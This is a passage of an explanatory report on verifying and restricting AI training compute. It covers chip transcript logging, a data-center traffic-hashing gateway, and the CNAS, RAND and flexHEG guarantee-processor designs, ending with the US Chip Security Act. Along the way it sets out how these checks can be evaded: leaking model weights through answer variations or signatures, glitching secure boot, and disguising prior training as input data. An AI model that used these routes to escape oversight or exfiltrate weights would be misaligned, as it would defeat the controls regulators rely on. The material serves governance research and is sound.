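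A regulator could already use replay to check a fairly cooperative company, but no published method meets Shavit's standard of withstanding a determined state. In April 2026, Ansari still classified proof-of-learning as "requires R&D", and Allen and colleagues list efficient validation of training as an open research question.

### What the chip logs miss

Even a perfect transcript check would cover only the chips that keep logs. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many of them without the necessary security features. A developer with enough of these older chips could train on them instead, so their number sets a lower limit on the size of run that the scheme can detect. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however,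 rates weight logging as moderately feasible within one to five years and describes it as worth trying on existing hardware.

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, which have no weights to log. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell these jobs apart from training, and until someone finds one, owners would have to be allowed to run some chips without logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor, which is a serious loophole. The classifiers described in the first section might narrow this loophole.

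The scheme also assumes that the most dangerous models come from very large training runs, though Shavit acknowledges that researchers disagree about this. Reinforcement learning complicates the scheme further. The model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so much of its training data does not exist when the run starts, and the prover cannot commit to it in advance. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier cannot require a random data order either. Producing the attempts is itself inference, so a rule would have to specify whether that compute counts toward the threshold.

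Limits on training compute leave a gap because a developer can often get better answers from a finished model by using more compute for inference. Snapshots could show which model a chip was serving, but not what users asked the model or how much work it did.

### Recording traffic at the data center's edge

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose instead to record what enters and leaves the data center. Their proposal is for clusters that serve language models to customers. A gateway device taps every cable between the cluster and the outside world, hashes the requests and answers, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The data center operator, who is the prover, keeps the original data.

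Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator sends the matching records to a private facility, which reruns the same requests on the declared model. If the new answers produce the same hashes, the records were accurate. The verifier learns the result but does not see the conversations. A verifier could guess the contents of a very short message and check the guess against its hash, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing at least ten tokens together.

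Random checks work well here for the same reason as in Shavit's scheme. If 0.1% of the records are false, the probability that 3,200 random checks all miss them is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%. The verifier therefore has a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic the data center handles. If the operator falsified only 0.01% of the records, that chance would fall to 27%. Both figures assume that a replay always exposes a false record.

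Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second would need at most 1,260 petabytes to store a year of traffic. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which is under 1% of the cost of such a data center. But many customers would dislike having a year of their conversations stored, even if the verifier never read them, and the archive would be a very attractive target for thieves.

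The gateway's most attractive feature is that neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fiber, gives the operator a copy of everything that processor sends, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that no other data went out. The operator supplies a component that evens out the timing of the hashes, so the verifier's processor cannot send secret signals through delays. The verifier monitors that component through another splitter.

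The gateway also overwrites parts of each message where someone could hide information, some of them with random values. To produce these values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. This avoids having to prove that a processor contains no backdoor, which is very hard when rival states are involved. The replay facility must still satisfy both sides, and Cankaya and colleagues leave its design to others.

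Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at a data center's edge carries 100 gigabits. They note that most of the components already exist, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That seems believable for the gateway alone, but a working system would also need physical monitoring to make sure that no information leaves the building by another route.

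Replay is not exact enough either, because small variations in a model's answers leave room for hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes a model give exactly the same answer every time would help a lot, and developers have begun to release it.

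The gateway also cannot record what happens inside the cluster. It makes the results of a secret training run harder to get out of the building, but does not directly prevent the run. Taps between the servers would reveal more, and Baker and colleagues describe how they might work. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. If confidential computing encrypts this traffic, the prover would have to make the keys available on secured chips. Baker and colleagues call it "an unsolved problem" to work out from the samples whether the cluster ran only the declared program.

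## CNAS, RAND and flexHEG designs for chips that check rules

Logs and network taps produce evidence that somebody has to check later. A chip that checked jobs against a rule itself would only have to report the result, and it could also block jobs that break the rule. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an early design for such a chip.

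### Operating licences and fixed clusters

CNAS proposes a hardened security module on every high-end data center AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, an operating licence. The licence would be a key for a single chip, and the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew it periodically. The issuer could refuse to renew it if the chip was found to have been smuggled or its owner refused a legally required check.

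A licence doesn't show what a chip is running, so CNAS relies on remote attestation to verify the workload. A developer could use it to prove how much computation a training run took or which dataset the run used.

Many of the parts already exist. iPhones use similar hardware to block unauthorized apps, and some multiplayer games use it to stop cheating. But CNAS warns that the commercial versions are not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, a weakness TEE.fail later confirmed. CNAS therefore suggests a staged rollout. Exported chips could first get an early form of licence through a firmware update. Tamper-evident chips would follow, for places where inspectors can visit occasionally, and then tamper-proof chips. This order makes sense, but it leaves the hardest case, a country that admits no inspectors, until last.

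Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues described two mechanisms in a RAND working paper of the same year, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. One, offline licensing, resembles the CNAS licence. The other, called "fixed set", lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance, so that a buyer cannot combine many small systems into a supercomputer. In 90 days, a group of 256 H100s could perform only about 4% of the operations needed to reach the EU's threshold. Nobody would have to inspect the workload. However, a developer could spread training that needs little communication over several groups, despite the slow links between them.

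### Verifying use and restricting it

Licences and fixed sets restrict what an owner can do, whereas attestation only verifies what the owner did. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that tamper evidence is enough for verification if nobody could tamper with a large number of chips unnoticed, because this deters a cheater who cares about being caught. A restriction also has to hold against an owner who no longer cares, such as a government that has just left a treaty, so the hardware must permanently disable the chip before the owner can get past the rule.

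Software in a TEE can't restrict anything by itself, because the owner can run other software instead. Petrie and Aarne point out that a firmware licence could impose the restriction if the regulator renewed it only after receiving evidence that recent work followed the rules. This would need no new hardware, but it would depend on secure boot. On some chips, an attacker can defeat secure boot by disturbing the voltage just as the chip checks a firmware signature, so that it accepts a forgery.

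### The parts of flexHEG

FlexHEG is the most ambitious of these designs. Petrie and Aarne's report is the technical volume of a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. It describes a small "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip and checks whether it complies with rules. A secure enclosure protects both the processor and the chip from tampering.

A separate processor has an advantage over checks built into the AI chip's own circuits because it can be small and simple, and its designers can publish everything about it without revealing NVIDIA's trade secrets. It also doesn't need to be very fast, since double-checking one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. It could check a different unit each time.

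The guarantee processor still needs reliable information about what the chip is doing. In the strongest version of the design, the processor controls an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter the chip. The interlock doesn't rely on knowledge of the chip's internals, so it can work with chips whose designs are secret. It also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. Before a job starts, the developer declares which chips will talk to each other, and the guarantee processors exchange keys only with those chips. A rule could require an outside body to approve the list first, which would enforce something like RAND's fixed set but let the group's size change. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic over an H100's NVLink connections would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's.

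The enclosure has the longest engineering history of any part of the design. Banks and governments have long used sealed cryptographic processors with similar protection. A typical enclosure has a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and sensors detect when a drill or probe changes the mesh's electrical properties. The device then erases its keys. To enforce a restriction, it could also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors through it. But if false alarms destroyed 0.1% of the chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s each year, the owner would lose 100 chips, worth about $3 million.

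AI chips are also harder to enclose securely than a bank's processor. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving a path for a probe. Chips also fail, and a technician cannot repair one without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding spare chips to larger enclosures, although a larger enclosure gives an attacker more surface to work on and more chips per break-in. They found no public break of the current top-rated devices, but they think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available. It is unclear how much that would cost per chip. An attack that costs $100,000 a chip would be a cheap way to steal one secret key, but using it to unlock 6,000 chips to train a model would cost $600 million.

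### Checking a rule without showing the work

A guarantee processor can decide whether a job complies in several ways. It can keep logs, as in Shavit's scheme, but an auditor then has to read them. It can also classify jobs automatically from their power use, memory use and communication, but like the classifiers run by cloud providers, it can raise false alarms and be fooled by disguised jobs. The obvious way for a wrongly flagged developer to clear its name would be to reveal the job.

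In a more exact method, the developer declares every operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and the processor recomputes random pieces and compares the results. The declarations form a graph of the whole computation. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs ten such operations a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then add a gigabyte to the graph every second, too much for each enclosure to keep a full copy for long. Developers could also agree to reach the chips only through approved software that has no commands for forbidden work. This would make checking much easier, but researchers who like to write their own low-level code would strongly dislike it.

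### Counting operations across many chips

To check a compute threshold, the enclosures need only the number of operations that could have contributed to the finished model, not the whole graph. Petrie and Aarne work out how to get this number.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000. If each chip kept a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and arrive at 5,000. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that has influenced its data:

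| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A computes | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B computes | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Every message carries the sender's log. For each chip s, the receiver keeps whichever count is higher, its own or the incoming one:

L(s) ← max[ L(s), L_incoming(s) ]

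The total is the sum of all the entries in the log. A's earlier operations come back to A listed under its own name, so A doesn't count them twice. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, and one for the 6,000 H100s in the EU example would be less than 0.2 megabytes.

A few precautions keep the count accurate. Each chip has to be switched off and on at the start to clear results of earlier work from its memory. If a chip sends a long message while it is still computing, the log at the front of the message could be out of date by the end. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for operations still to come and halts the message if the chip exceeds it.

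Outside data are a bigger problem, because a developer could train a model up to the limit, export it, and load it into a "new" run disguised as training data. The interlock can hash everything that enters, so that an auditor can later confirm that the material with that hash was, for example, human-written text. Or the rule could impose a waiting period on outside data. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months plus the running time. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.) A chatbot couldn't work with that delay, because it has to receive its users' messages immediately. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely as long as the interlock logged the running total.

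The scheme's weakest part is the count of operations on each chip, which it takes as given. The interlock might get this count from the chip's own counters, from the code sent to the chip or from its power use. Relying on the counters would again require trusting the chip. Power use is hard to fake but gives only a rough count, because the energy per operation varies. The count may also miss work on results that a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts at a reasoning problem, which are common in modern training.

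While the job runs, only encrypted data and logs travel between enclosures. When the developer exports the finished model, the guarantee processor adds a signed certificate with the operation count. In its detailed form, the certificate lists every chip session and its share of the work, so a regulator who read it would learn how large the cluster was and how the developer divided the job. A single total would be enough for a threshold rule and would reveal much less. The developer receives the certificate first and decides whether to pass it on.

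| | Operating licence | Fixed set | FlexHEG operation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A renewed key for each chip | A list of chips that may connect | The job's traffic and the agreed counting rule |
| What the verifier learns | Which chips have a current licence | The largest fast cluster the owner can build | A signed total, or a count for each chip |
| What stays hidden | The whole workload | The whole workload | Code, data and weights |
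| What the verifier must trust | The security module and the licence issuer | The chip's networking controls | The guarantee processor, the enclosure and each chip's local count |

### Who can change the rules

The "flexible" in flexHEG means that the rules can be updated. Today's threshold may be useless in three years, so a guarantee processor would accept new rules if at least k of n named parties signed them. With five parties and k = 3, any three could change a rule or block a change. Raising k to 4 would make abuse harder, but any two parties could then block every update, including urgent security fixes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that small adjustments, such as moving a threshold within a set range, might need fewer signatures than a new system.

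Owners will want to know that no update can let someone use the processor to spy on them. Petrie and Aarne require the design to have no surveillance backdoors, but a requirement doesn't prove that a finished device meets it. Publishing the code helps, because an owner could read an update and see what it reports. But their scheme also allows an update to change how the device accepts later updates, so enough signatories acting together could weaken the protection one step at a time. A permanent limit on what the processor can send out would be more convincing than any voting rule. The limit would have to be very strict, since a compromised processor could hide a few bits of stolen data in the random-looking parts of an ordinary digital signature.

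### Cost and time

Published cost figures for flexHEG are guesses about how much extra developers would tolerate paying. Petrie and Aarne guess 1% to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if a regulation required flexHEG, and 20% with strong political support. For 6,000 H100s at $30,000 each, that is $1.8 million to $36 million. Nobody knows yet which of these limits a real device would meet.

CNAS thinks leading chipmakers could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for adding flexHEG to all the leading chip designs. They expect the new chips to take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones, based on how quickly earlier NVIDIA generations stopped being useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, frontier developers would come to depend on the new chips between mid-2030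 and late 2034. The fully integrated version is already too late for Petrie and Aarne's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027.

They therefore prefer to retrofit existing servers. The most promising candidate is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data center operators already swap these cards for other makers' versions, and Amazon uses its own as a security barrier between customers. Data that stay on the NVLink connections inside a rack would not pass through a flexHEG card. This is less of a problem for large training runs, which are too big for one rack. Even if each of the 72 chips in a modern rack were three times as fast as an H100, the rack could perform less than 4% of the EU threshold's operations in 90 days. But an attacker could detach an added card more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so each retrofitted server would also need an enclosure.

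Petrie and Aarne describe a far simpler prototype that takes detailed power measurements from outside the chip. They leave the trustworthy processor, the tamper-evident enclosure and the automated checks to future projects.

### Would anyone trust it?

Two rival states would both have to believe that the guarantee processor contains no backdoor. Publishing the design is not enough, because a factory could build something else. Inspectors could take random chips apart and compare them with the design, or each enclosure could contain three processors from different manufacturers, with the majority deciding. Using three processors protects against one dishonest manufacturer, but Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker might also use a compromised processor to sabotage the owner's chips. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose avoids much of this difficulty, so it seems the better starting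 point for agreements between rivals, even though it covers only traffic at the data center's edge.

Security engineers worry that a mechanism able to switch off chips will attract people who want to switch them off. In an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such controls create single points of failure for hackers to exploit. CNAS replies that its proposal needs no secret monitoring and no insecure back door. The reply is fair about secrecy, but a licence that a government can decline to renew is still a kill switch, even if it is disclosed. Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen key or one abusive government, but does little for a company whose own government controls enough of the signatures. Such a company is much safer with a device that only verifies than with one that can also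 shut the chips down.

Digital rights management, the technology meant to stop people copying films and games, is also a discouraging precedent. Once one person breaks such a system and publishes the method, everyone else can use it. Some hardware locks could fail in the same way. Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure that withholds the chip's firmware after tampering, and they concede that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak the firmware and unlock every chip. A physical attack that has to be repeated on each enclosure is harder to carry out at scale. Thousands of attacks in one data center take time and staff, and inspectors can look for the damage, whereas nobody could check people's homes for pirated films.

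Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND paper, has stressed a limit that better engineering can't remove. Algorithms keep improving, so developers need less compute over time to reach a given level of ability. Even if a chip counts operations perfectly, the threshold it enforces becomes less useful each year. Updating the rules to lower the threshold helps, but it brings in many more developers, and eventually the relevant runs may fit on old chips that have no guarantee processor.

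### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act is a small test of what is politically possible. It would require makers of advanced AI chips to have a way to verify where the chips are, to prevent smuggling to China, but it does not concern workloads. The draft allows for facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

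Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed it and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff never put this in writing and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's recollection. It is easy to believe, though, because NVIDIA was already offering a tool for the purpose.

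That tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to government auditors. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting out GPUs to use it. A Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the wider compliance program as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, probably no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power. Three days after the announcement, NVIDIA's chief executive promoted the tool in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), took no position on the Chip Security Act.

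The act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures to that bill, with the Chip Security Act among the candidates. On December 3 the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, though Congress had not yet voted on the package by December 5.

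A rule about where chips are located took about 19 months and a smuggling scandal to get this close to becoming law, even though NVIDIA had already built a tool that helped and lawmakers in both parties wanted to keep chips out of China. A rule about what chips compute would have neither advantage, and it would apply to American developers as well.
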